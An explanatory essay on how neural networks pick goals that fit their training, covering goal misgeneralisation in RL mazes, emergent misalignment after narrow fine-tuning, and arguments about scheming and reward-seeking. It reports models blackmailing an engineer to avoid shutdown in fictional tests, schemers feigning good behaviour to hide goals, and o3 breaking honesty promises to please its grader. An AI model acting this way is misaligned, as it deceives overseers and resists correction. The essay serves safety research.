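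The agent differs from the ideal reasoner partly because its evidence is weaker. The reasoner saw an expert walk to the cheese, while an agent sees only the results of its own moves, and a trip to an empty corner doesn't reveal where the reward was. The generalised posterior reflects this because an episode's regret is at most 1, so a failure lowers the weight of the policy that produced it by a factor of at most e (about 2.7). Overturning odds of 256 to 1 would therefore take at least six failures instead of one. Six is still far fewer than 15,600, so weaker evidence can't fully explain the difference.

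Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer another reason. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy that ignores the cheese loses at most 1 in each disambiguating maze, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. Training that stops within ε of the best return can therefore end at this policy whenever α is no larger than ε. They prove only that this can happen. Whether training produces the corner-seeking policy rather than one of the many others within ε of the best depends on inductive bias.

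In the maze with the dish, standard training still misgeneralised after 200 million steps when 0.1% of the levels were disambiguating, but it gradually stopped misgeneralising as training continued towards 1,500 million. At lower shares, it did not match most of the regret-based methods even after 1,500 million steps. These results are compatible with the outcome depending on the total number of disambiguating mazes. Training succeeded with about 15,600 of them at a share of 1% and with up to 11,700 at 0.1%, but fell short with about 1,200 at 0.01%. A Bayesian learner would also respond mainly to the total, though it should need far fewer of these mazes.

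The regret-based methods keep a store of 4,096 mazes, estimate the agent's regret in each, and train the agent on those where it is highest. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret exactly where the cheese is away from the corner, so such mazes soon fill much of the store. Nobody has to guess the unintended goal in advance. The strongest version also computes the best possible return exactly and edits stored mazes, moving walls and the mouse but not the cheese. This editing could turn about 16 disambiguating mazes into many more, so the method's success doesn't show that an agent can learn the intended goal from 16 examples.

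Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable also comes within ε of the best return after any change in the distribution of mazes. Practical methods fall short of this guarantee. When the store contained no disambiguating mazes and the edits could not create any, the mouse still went to the corner. In the environment with keys and chests, a version that estimated the best return from the agent's own attempts did worse than standard training. This version underestimated the regret because high returns are hard to reach by chance there. Selecting mazes by low return instead of high regret also fails, because the store fills with mazes where walls keep the mouse from reaching the cheese.

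### Simple preferences before conditional ones

In the cheese maze, the experimenters decide how often a disambiguating case occurs. In other environments this depends on the agent's own behaviour. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees on a 10-by-10 grid that holds up to ten trees, with a reward of 1 for each tree. With n trees standing, the probability that a new one appears at each step is

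0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11

with a minimum of one in a million. This is about 29% with nine trees and 9% with one, but with none left the agent waits a million steps on average. The best policy is to chop less when trees are scarce.

At first the agent chopped so clumsily that ten trees were usually standing, and getting better at chopping always increased its reward. This experience was consistent with both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". The agent then became skilled enough to clear most of its grids and earned almost nothing for a long period. After that it learned to leave the last few trees alone, and eventually it chopped readily only when at least seven were standing. When the experimenters set the minimum regrowth to zero, the agent wiped out the trees and never recovered, because with no trees left it could not learn the intended goal of chopping sustainably.

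*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post, interprets this pattern as a simple goal followed by a more complex one, and conjectures that simple goals occupy more of parameter space. The 256 grids in the experiment were parallel copies used to train a single agent, though the post treats them as repeated runs. But Shah and colleagues report the same pattern with other random seeds.

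The order of events fits the conjecture, but nobody measured the complexity of either policy. A simpler explanation is that chopping a tree earns reward immediately, whereas deforestation reduces reward only many steps later, so an agent would probably learn to chop first regardless of how complex the two policies are. A comment on the post similarly suggests that the order in which training finds solutions may matter more than how much space they fill.

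Another experiment by Shah and colleagues fits the idea of a single simplest goal less well. An agent earned reward by collecting apples while monsters chased it, and it could collect shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters nearby during training. In longer tests, they kept collecting shields after destroying all the monsters, but less than an agent that always preferred shields would have. Their behaviour was closer to a blend of the intended goal and the simplest alternative than to a choice between them.

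### Does the order of training matter?

A posterior depends on which data the learner has seen, not on their order. Brown and Young tested whether this holds for agents by training some in two stages, with a different target in each. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked. This is compatible with Bayesian learning, since the earlier data still count. But when the two targets shared a feature, reversing the stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

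They explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the target's features, in proportion to their salience, until they sum to a fixed level. A simplified version shows the effect of order. Suppose shape is four times as salient as colour and the fixed level is 1.

- Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 0.8 and "red" 0.2.
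- Training next on a red ring starts from 0.2, because the ring is also red. The remaining 0.8 splits into 0.64 for "ring" and 0.16 more for "red".

The agent ends up preferring crosses to rings, but it would prefer rings if the stages were reversed. A Gaussian process that used the same saliences as its prior variances and received both targets as data would value both shapes at 2/3.

After a single stage, though, the model divides value among features exactly as the kernel did in the earlier two-cue example. Across 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects, a version that ignored stage order predicted preferences almost as well as the full model. Order does affect which goal an agent pursues, but in these mazes it accounts for only a small part of the variation.

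## What do language models learn from narrow fine-tuning?

Most of the networks discussed so far began training with random weights, but developers train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples of how it should respond. A Bayesian learner's posterior after one set of data becomes its prior for the next, so if fine-tuning resembles Bayesian inference, its prior comes from pretraining. A behaviour then counts as simple if a small change to the pretrained model can produce it.

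### From bad advice to general harm

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. The model also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Its rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports it in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a wider set of 48. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect under many other conditions, including reinforcement learning.

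The training data, thousands of examples of bad medical advice, fit both the rule "give bad medical advice" and the rule "be harmful in general". A harmless answer to a cooking question would rule out the general one, but the training set contains only medical questions. The narrow rule seems like the obvious one to a human reader, and experts in a survey failed to predict that models would learn the general one.

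Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, investigated why narrow fine-tuning can make a model generally misaligned. In their early experiments, a model given ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to general questions about 40% of the time and bad answers to medical questions about 60% of the time. Adding good advice on other subjects did not confine the bad advice to medicine. The model still became generally misaligned when bad advice made up only a sixth of the data. At a dilution of 1 to 12, the general misalignment disappeared, but so did nearly all the bad medical advice. These results are hard to reconcile with a Bayesian choice between "give bad medical advice" and "be harmful in general", because every piece of good advice should count heavily against the second rule.

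The team obtained the narrow rule by adding to the training loss a penalty that grew as the fine-tuned model's word probabilities moved away from the original model's on subjects other than medicine. Models trained this way gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The network could therefore learn the narrow rule, but ordinary training did not produce it.

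### Comparing the two solutions

Soligo and colleagues then compared the general and narrow solutions. Each of their measures corresponds roughly to the likelihood, the prior density or the posterior width. The last two make up the Occam factor.

| Finding about the general solution | Corresponding term |
|---|---|
| Lower loss on the training data | Likelihood |
| Smaller change to the model for a given loss | Prior density |
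| Slower rise in loss when noise is added | Posterior width |

The second row assumes a bell-shaped prior centred on the pretrained weights. If its standard deviation is s, the density at a change of length r is proportional to exp(−r²/2s²), so a modest difference in length can change the density greatly. For example, a general solution 10s from the pretrained weights would have about 3.6 billion times the prior density of a narrow one 12s away.

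The noise test is a looser match to the Bayesian argument. The experimenters replaced the trained change x with √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y, where y is random noise at right angles to x. If y has the same length as x, as the formula suggests, the narrow solution received more noise in absolute terms because it was longer, which could explain part of its fragility. The test also measures how steeply the loss rises on average, whereas the volume around a solution depends mostly on its flattest directions.

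The general solution had a lower loss, so the two solutions did not fit the data equally well. With 6,000 examples, a loss advantage of only 0.01 per example multiplies the odds in its favour by e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶. Even a learner with no preference for simplicity would have chosen the general solution, so the experiment cannot show which of two rules pretraining would favour if both fit equally well.

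It is unclear why the general solution fits better. One possibility is that the narrow rule needs an internal test for whether a question is medical, and that even an occasional error in this test adds a lot to the loss. If the test fails on 2% of the training examples and makes the expected answer a thousand times less probable each time, the average loss rises by 0.02 × ln 1000, or about 0.14. But a language model should rarely mistake a medical question for anything else.

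When the team removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution turned into the general one, so the narrow solution was not a separate minimum of the ordinary loss. This limits the comparison with Occam factors, which describe the width of a peak in the posterior. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for other minima by varying the learning schedule, but found no strong case of a model that fitted the narrow data equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

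Soligo and colleagues also report that the general solution affects the model's behaviour on pretraining text more than the narrow one does. This suggests that pretraining had already given the model an efficient way to represent harmfulness, though it doesn't explain why.

### A distribution over characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explicitly Bayesian explanation. To predict novels, speeches and forum posts, a language model has to learn how characters of many kinds behave. A chatbot's answers are then the model's prediction of what one particular character, the Assistant, would write.

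In the formal version of the persona selection model, pretraining produces a distribution over characters that the Assistant might be, and each training example is evidence about which one it is. An answer with an unrequested security flaw is more probable from a malicious or sarcastic character than from a competent, ethical one. Training on such answers therefore makes malicious and sarcastic characters more probable, and the model takes on their other behaviour too. Few characters in pretraining text give harmful medical advice but are considerate about everything else, so on this account the narrow rule of being harmful only about medicine starts with a low prior.

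Marks and colleagues cite a harmless example, in which a model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance saying that the United States has 38 states. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who found that a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, grew stronger in misaligned models. Adjusting it raised or lowered the rate of misaligned answers. The pattern is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

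In a discussion of the persona selection model, a critic objected that the account would have fitted just as well if the model trained on insecure code had stayed harmless. The critic argued that most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who know little about security, so a harmless model could also have been drawing the right conclusion from the code. Marks replied that the flaws in the training set look deliberate because they appear in the answers for no apparent reason. The critic disputed this but agreed that the result with the bird names was harder to dismiss.

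Base rates matter less than the critic suggests if the examples count as independent evidence. Suppose careless programmers outnumber malicious ones by a thousand to one, and a malicious programmer is only 1% more likely to produce each example. After 6,000 examples, the evidence favours malice by 1.01⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶ to one. A strict Bayesian learner would then be almost certain of malice, but the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers well under half the time. Either training discounts repeated evidence, as Wurgaft and colleagues found in their in-context learning experiments, or much of the probability remains on characters who misbehave only in code.

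### The same answers with a different purpose

If the examples act as evidence about a character, changing what they imply about that character should change what the model learns, even if the answers stay the same. Betley's team tested this with a second dataset that kept the insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. An ethical assistant would also write insecure code when asked for this reason, so the likelihood ratio between the characters is close to 1. Models trained on this dataset did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests.

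Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this effect into a training method. They added an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to every fine-tuning example, then tested the model without it. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. An instruction describing the code's hidden flaws also worked, but a similarly worded placebo that didn't mention flaws did not.

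The method can separate two traits that always occur together in the training data. When every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, models trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" later answered in English, often in capitals. Tan and colleagues then changed the prior directly by first teaching a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the explicit instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" was weaker than the explicit instruction to write in capitals.

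Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model as a whole to change. This agrees with the Bayesian account, in which an expected observation shifts the posterior very little. It also follows from gradient descent alone, since an answer that is already probable produces a small gradient.

Later work found that the misalignment had often become conditional. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, retested models trained on the educational version of the insecure code. GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Adding a note about preparing class materials, like the notes in the training data, raised the rate to 7.1%. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect, at 0.3%.

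Some triggers are hard to interpret as evidence about character. In one experiment, models were trained on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". After training, the models almost never gave their name as Hitler when they had no instruction. With the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", they did so in a substantial share of answers, though results varied widely between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that instructions revive a suppressed behaviour more strongly when they produce internal activity closer to that of the training instruction.

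The original contrast between the datasets also did not appear when Nadaf fine-tuned a smaller model, a 14-billion-parameter member of Alibaba's Qwen family, on both. The models trained on unrequested flaws gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. The first training step pushed harder towards misaligned answers when the flaws were unrequested, but the difference was only about 7% of the push that both datasets shared.

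### Blocking the character during training

Nadaf's main experiment tested whether emergent misalignment depends on a representation of character that exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the same Qwen model a set of answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one describing the speaker as cautious. The answers were identical, so differences in the model's internal activity came from the description. Nadaf extracted the main directions of these differences for four unrelated subjects. The directions for different subjects overlapped about 650 times as much as random directions would.

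Removing all activity along these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding activity along the directions to a model that had not been trained on the bad advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to as much as 45.4%. These results are good evidence that the directions help cause the misalignment.

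These results do not show that the directions carry only the general character, because the bad advice that the model was supposed to learn disappeared too. Soligo's team showed that a model can give bad medical advice without being generally misaligned, so an intervention that removed only the general solution should have left the narrow one. The evidence also comes from one model. Removing the activity after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so the directions matter more for acquiring the behaviour than for expressing it.

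Nadaf also tested a prediction related to the local learning coefficient. If the model could change character along a flat direction, where the original loss barely rises, such changes would occupy a lot of volume and fine-tuning would make them easily. Nadaf found no such direction. The loss rose with the square of the distance along every direction tested, as in a regular model, and the total curvature was about seven times that along random directions. A prior derived from the pretraining loss would therefore penalise a step in these directions more than a random step of the same length. However, a small change in a steep direction alters the outputs a lot, which fits the small size of the general solution.

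### Similarity to the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that misalignment spreads from the training data to similar prompts and fades with distance. They reject the idea that the model acquires an evil character. To measure distance, they recorded the original model's internal activity on each prompt and compared it with the average activity on the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers to 822 test prompts for harmfulness.

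The Spearman correlation between distance and harmfulness, which compares rankings, averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, so closer prompts usually led to more harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07. However, these figures describe averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer gave the best result for each model, so distance predicts individual answers less well than −0.73 suggests.

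This resembles a kernel, which spreads what a model learns from one input to others according to their similarity. Suppose a linear kernel compares inputs by their internal activity, and each of n training examples pushes the model equally hard towards harm. The change at a new prompt with activity x is then proportional to

Σᵢ x · xᵢ = n · (x · μ)

where μ is the average activity on the training prompts. The change depends only on the prompt's similarity to that average, which is close to what Li and colleagues measured. No step in this calculation selects a rule or a character.

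The format of the data had a large effect too. When the experimenters changed the format of training examples but kept the content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into code that returned the same advice, the misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average. They also found that the internal direction associated with misalignment differs between datasets. In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%, which an account based on a single evil character would not predict.

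Their direct test of the persona explanation is less convincing. They instructed four models to act evil and found an average correlation of −0.08 between distance and harmfulness, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. But with the instruction, the correlation ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. Also, in Marks and colleagues' account, the conversation shifts the distribution over characters. The Assistant therefore need not be the same character in every context, and a prompt that resembles the training data could favour the harmful ones.

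When Li and colleagues paraphrased a question or added a few random words or word fragments to it, the harmfulness of the answers changed substantially, but distance barely predicted how. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's harmfulness scores predicted the changes better, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75. Fitting this direction requires fine-tuning the model first, so researchers cannot use it to forecast the result of training.

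One of Dubiński's experiments shows features of both accounts. Models were fine-tuned on recipes that included a poisonous ingredient only if they involved fish or seafood. The harmless recipes were evidence against "be harmful in general", and the fine-tuned models gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip. It had learned something narrower than general harm but much broader than poisoning seafood recipes.

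### How stable is the effect?

Superficial properties of the data can also produce misleading results. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternately fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky and safe financial advice. The misalignment seemed to vanish after only 40 safe examples, and further risky advice failed to bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, risky advice could misalign the model again, and most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared. The original safe examples were consistent with learning either to give safe advice or to write long answers.

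Rao and colleagues conclude that the effect is brittle and that the evidence for it is less robust than earlier papers suggested. But they reproduced emergent misalignment itself and studied only one model in depth, so their result counts mainly against claims about how quickly training can reverse it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that measured rates vary considerably with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers, and that the reason for the broad generalisation is still contested.

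### Training that carries over to new situations

Developers face the same problem when they want good behaviour to spread. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced one kind of unethical behaviour in its Claude models. In fictional tests, a model working towards a goal has the chance to do something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22% of cases, averaged over three tests.

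| Further training data | Amount | Misaligned cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, on a larger scale | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The second and third rows show how much the reasons matter, since the AI acted well in both sets of training examples. One possible Bayesian explanation is that many kinds of character might pass up an opportunity for blackmail, including one that never considered it, so good behaviour alone doesn't establish which character the AI has. Most of these characters would be unlikely to explain why blackmail would be wrong, so an answer that does explain it narrows the possibilities.

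The last row suggests that distance doesn't fully explain the results. In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks, whereas in the tests the AI faces the dilemma and acts. Yet the advice data worked as well as 28 times as much data that was more similar to the tests, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. Part of the reason was the quality of the answers, which Claude had rewritten to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%.

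Kutasov and colleagues think the failure arose because Claude's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so on an unfamiliar kind of task the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters, many of them from science fiction. In one test it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. To change what models expect of AI characters, they trained them on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. A large set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. They say they do not fully understand why the documents work better than conversations containing the same information.

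These experiments varied several things at once, but Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, held the fine-tuning data fixed. Before fine-tuning, they trained models on documents discussing different specifications of how an AI should behave. Models given identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had described. The Bayesian account predicts this when the data fit more than one set of values and only the prior changes. A kernel account could also explain this, because the documents also change the internal activity that determines which inputs the model treats as similar.

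## Is the simplest goal that fits likely to be the intended one?

Documents about a specification can steer a model towards the intended values, but developers would hardly need them if the simplest goal that fits were usually the intended one. Evidence that networks prefer simple solutions doesn't show that those solutions are the intended ones. If going to the corner and getting the cheese both fit a mouse's training, a strong preference for simplicity leads it to the corner, whichever goal its designers intended.

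### What the theorems cover

Machine learning researchers accept Occam's razor partly because of theorems. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that these theorems do not support the version of the razor that researchers now apply to neural networks.

The classical theorems concern a class of models, meaning all the models a learner can choose from. If the class is inflexible enough, every model in it will probably have nearly the same error on new data as on the training data. For a class of |H| models and m training examples, a standard bound on the gap between the two errors is

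gap ≤ √[(ln |H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

and it holds for all the models at once with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 models, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 2.3 percentage points. Any 1,000 models chosen in advance get this guarantee, however complicated each of them is. The maze's lookup tables, which list a destination for each of the 14,520 arrangements, form a class of 121^14,520 models. For them the formula gives 187 percentage points, which is no limit at all.

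Large networks can memorise random labels, so their class is also too flexible to give a useful bound on generalisation error. Researchers therefore explain their success by saying that training picks a simple model from the many that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem linking the simplicity of an individual model to good generalisation. They doubt that one is possible, because a model is simple only relative to the language used to describe it. For example, the curves sin(αx) have a single parameter, yet there are arbitrarily large sets of points that they can divide into two groups in every possible way. On this view, anyone who appeals to simplicity is making an unstated, substantive assumption that the models we call simple are the good ones.

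Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that bounds like the one Valle Pérez and colleagues derived from the Bayesian evidence are tight only when the models that fit have a high prior probability. That is an assumption about the task. They are right, but no theorem could guarantee low error without such an assumption. A learner that fits every training set perfectly will also fit random labels, and its error on new random labels cannot fall below chance. Any explanation of why networks generalise must therefore describe the tasks as well as the networks.

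In ordinary prediction, the simplest pattern that fits the data is plausibly the true one, because nature may contain simple patterns or people may collect and label data in ways that produce them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) notes in *Scheming AIs* that goals are different. A bias towards simplicity helps a learner find the facts if the facts tend to be simple, but unless there are moral facts, there is no true goal for a simple goal to approximate.

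Even a classical guarantee would not help a learner choose between goals, because it assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. As long as the cheese stays in the corner, "go to the corner" satisfies the guarantee as well as "go to the cheese" does. The two goals lead to different behavior only when the distribution changes, and then the theorem no longer applies.

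### Complex values and short pointers

One argument for pessimism is that human values are more complex than the shortcuts that could stand in for them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, citing the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, point out that acting on human values may take many contingent rules, exceptions and fine moral distinctions. They imagine developers supplying a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications that together define one ideal way of behaving. A much simpler heuristic could comply with these documents on most training inputs. The free energy formula implies that a Bayesian learner with limited data may then favor the heuristic. Developers could make this worse by compressing a finished model to run on a phone or a robot, since compression tends to sacrifice performance for lower complexity.

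The argument shows that such a failure is possible but not how likely it is, because nobody has estimated the LLC of a network that acts on human values or of one that follows a shortcut.

The usual reply is that a goal need not contain a full description of what it aims at. A language model already represents honesty, helpfulness and what people want, because these concepts help it predict text. To pursue "what the user wants", it needs only a pointer, a way to connect that concept to its choice of actions. In the maze calculation, the evidence for "go to the cheese" fell from 1/4 to 1/1,024 when the learner had no ready-made category for cheese, whereas a pretrained model already has categories for many human concerns.

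Carlsmith roughly estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept and how many it needs to point to one it already has. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most about a million parameters. A model with 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about 10¹⁵, could give each one a different 50-bit label. At one parameter per bit, pointing to a typical concept would take about 50 parameters.

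This removes most of the disadvantage of complex values, but it doesn't favor the intended goal over the alternatives. A language model also has the concepts "what the user will approve of" and "what earns reward", and pointers to them should be about as short as a pointer to the intended goal.

### Would a hidden goal be simpler?

Small differences between pointers to goals matter in the dispute over scheming. A schemer behaves well in training to serve a hidden goal, for instance because it expects that behaving badly would lead training to change that goal. If it does this competently, it earns the same rewards as a system with the intended goal, so only inductive bias can favour one over the other.

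Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has argued that a preference for simplicity favours schemers. As Carlsmith reports the argument, Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the program needed to rewrite the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. He treats this length as a sum:

complexity = world model + planning procedure + goal

The candidates all have the same world model and planning procedure, so they differ only in their goals. An intent-aligned system must have one particular goal, while many different long-term goals give a system a reason to scheme. Training that favours simplicity can pick the simplest of these long-term goals.

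Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters that the network itself uses, since this avoids choosing a programming language. He agrees that schemers can probably have simpler goals but expects the saving to be very small. By the estimate above, the saving is at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. He also questions whether only the goal differs, because a schemer has to work out when to play along, and this reasoning may need extra parameters.

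Whether 50 parameters is a small saving depends on why training favours simplicity. The explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses that earn reward. In that case, saving one part in twenty billion would hardly matter. But under a prior that halves with each extra bit, a saving of 50 bits multiplies the odds by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. If the intended goal had a loss lower by 0.01 per example, about 3,500 examples would cancel this advantage. A competent schemer, however, would have the same loss as a model with the intended goal, so the data would not cancel it.

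The simplicity argument also implies that if training reliably found the simplest long-term goal, that goal might have nothing to do with the training tasks. Carlsmith imagines a system that is trained to collect gold coins and ends up wanting to maximise hydrogen. He is sceptical of such predictions. The CoinRun agents fit them poorly, since they learned to run to the end of the level, though they were far too limited to scheme. Concepts that are prominent in training may be easier to turn into goals, but that would help the intended goal too. The argument is also in tension with itself, because if training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones, a schemer cannot protect its goal by behaving well and so has less reason to scheme.

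### Counting goals

The counting argument leads to a similar conclusion without reference to simplicity. According to this argument, many more goals would lead a capable system to scheme than to behave well for the intended reasons, so a system that does well in training is probably a schemer.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that, by the same reasoning, neural networks could not generalise. In the seven-input experiment, nearly all the functions that fitted the 64 training labels did no better than chance on the other inputs, yet trained networks did well on them when the target was simple. We can't predict what training will produce from the number of possibilities unless we also know how much weight training gives each one.

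Defenders of the counting argument reply that the objection counts functions when it should count programs or parameter settings. Counting and simplicity then come to the same thing. If a program has N bits and a behaviour depends on only k of them, the other N − k bits can take any value, so

share of programs with the behaviour = 2^(N−k) / 2^N = 2^(−k)

Memorising 64 arbitrary labels fixes about 64 bits of a program. If a simple rule fixes only 20 bits, about 2⁴⁴ times as many programs implement the rule as memorise the labels, so counting programs predicts good generalisation.

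For scheming, the important point is that "pursue some goal or other" leaves the goal's bits free. Suppose it takes 50 bits to point at any one of 2⁵⁰ concepts, every concept could serve as a schemer's goal, and reasoning about when to play along takes s extra bits. The intended goal then has a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰. Each schemer has a weight of only 2^(−50−s), but there are about 2⁵⁰ of them, so their combined weight is 2^(−s). The odds in favour of scheming are

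2^(−s) / 2^(−50) = 2^(50−s)

Scheming is favoured by about a trillion to one if s is 10, and disfavoured by the same odds if s is 90. If only one concept in a thousand gives a reason to scheme, the break-even value of s falls from 50 to about 40.

In this example, each schemer is more complex than the system with the intended goal, but a schemer of some kind can still be the most likely result. Carlsmith warns against confusing these two claims. Calling the whole class of schemers "simple" may mean only that it has a high prior probability, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

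| Argument | What counts as simple | Advantage for scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's | A short program after rewriting | The difference in length between the goals |
| Carlsmith's, for storing a concept | Few parameters | At most about a million in a trillion |
| Carlsmith's, for pointing at a stored concept | Few parameters | At most about 50 in a trillion |
| Counting, in the example above | Few fixed bits | Odds of 2^(50−s) |

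Much of the disagreement concerns s, the extra description length that scheming requires. Defenders of the counting argument expect it to be small in a powerful system, which can already plan ahead and understand its own training. But deception also takes extra computation, because a schemer has to keep track of both the truth and the pretence it maintains. A prior that penalises running time as well as length would therefore make scheming less probable. Neither side has measured the extra length or the extra computation in a real network.

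### Models that aim at the grader

There is more evidence about a related goal, reward itself. A reward-seeker works out what its grader (the process that scores its answers) will reward and acts accordingly. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking, which means earning high reward through actions the designers did not intend. A model that considers faking a test result but refrains because the grader would probably notice is seeking reward without reward hacking.

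A reward-seeker and a model with the intended goal act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by changing what the model believes. They fine-tune two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set describes a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other swaps these preferences. The more the copies' behaviour differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preferences, the more the model seeks reward. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be less reliable, because a capable model might recognise the test.

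The team applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and finishing the work. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time after documents in which the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time after documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

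Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on matters of style, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. Comparisons between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed little, whereas a model that had simply become more responsive to documents would have shifted in those too. Another OpenAI model, trained to cheat on tests, shifted towards the grader by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

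The trend may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

If reward-seeking arises, it may be harder to remove than the CoinRun agents' habit of running to the end of the level. Moving the coin makes the end of the level a worse predictor of reward. Changing the tasks cannot make the grader's judgement a worse predictor, because that judgement determines the reward. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect that more varied training examples may not be enough to remove reward-seeking.

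### Simplicity or fitness?

More varied training might even encourage reward-seeking, according to *Physics of RL*, a post that presents a toy model of reinforcement learning. This could be because one general strategy is simpler than many specific ones, or because the general strategy earns more reward and so spreads.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Related work describes fitness effects with equations from the study of evolution. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which in its simplest form is

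change in the average trait ∝ covariance(trait, reward)

In a small simulation, a trait that did not affect the reward still became more common when it tended to accompany good actions, and rarer when it tended to accompany bad ones. If no action displayed a trait, the trait could not spread, just as a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero under Bayes' rule.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar equation to predict how a language model's behaviour will change. If a share π of answers shows some behaviour, and these answers score g standard deviations above the alternatives, the log-odds L of the behaviour grow at a rate of

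dL/dt ≈ c · g · π(1 − π)

where c depends on the training method. The developers could predict changes more accurately by combining a behaviour's initial frequency with its advantage in reward.

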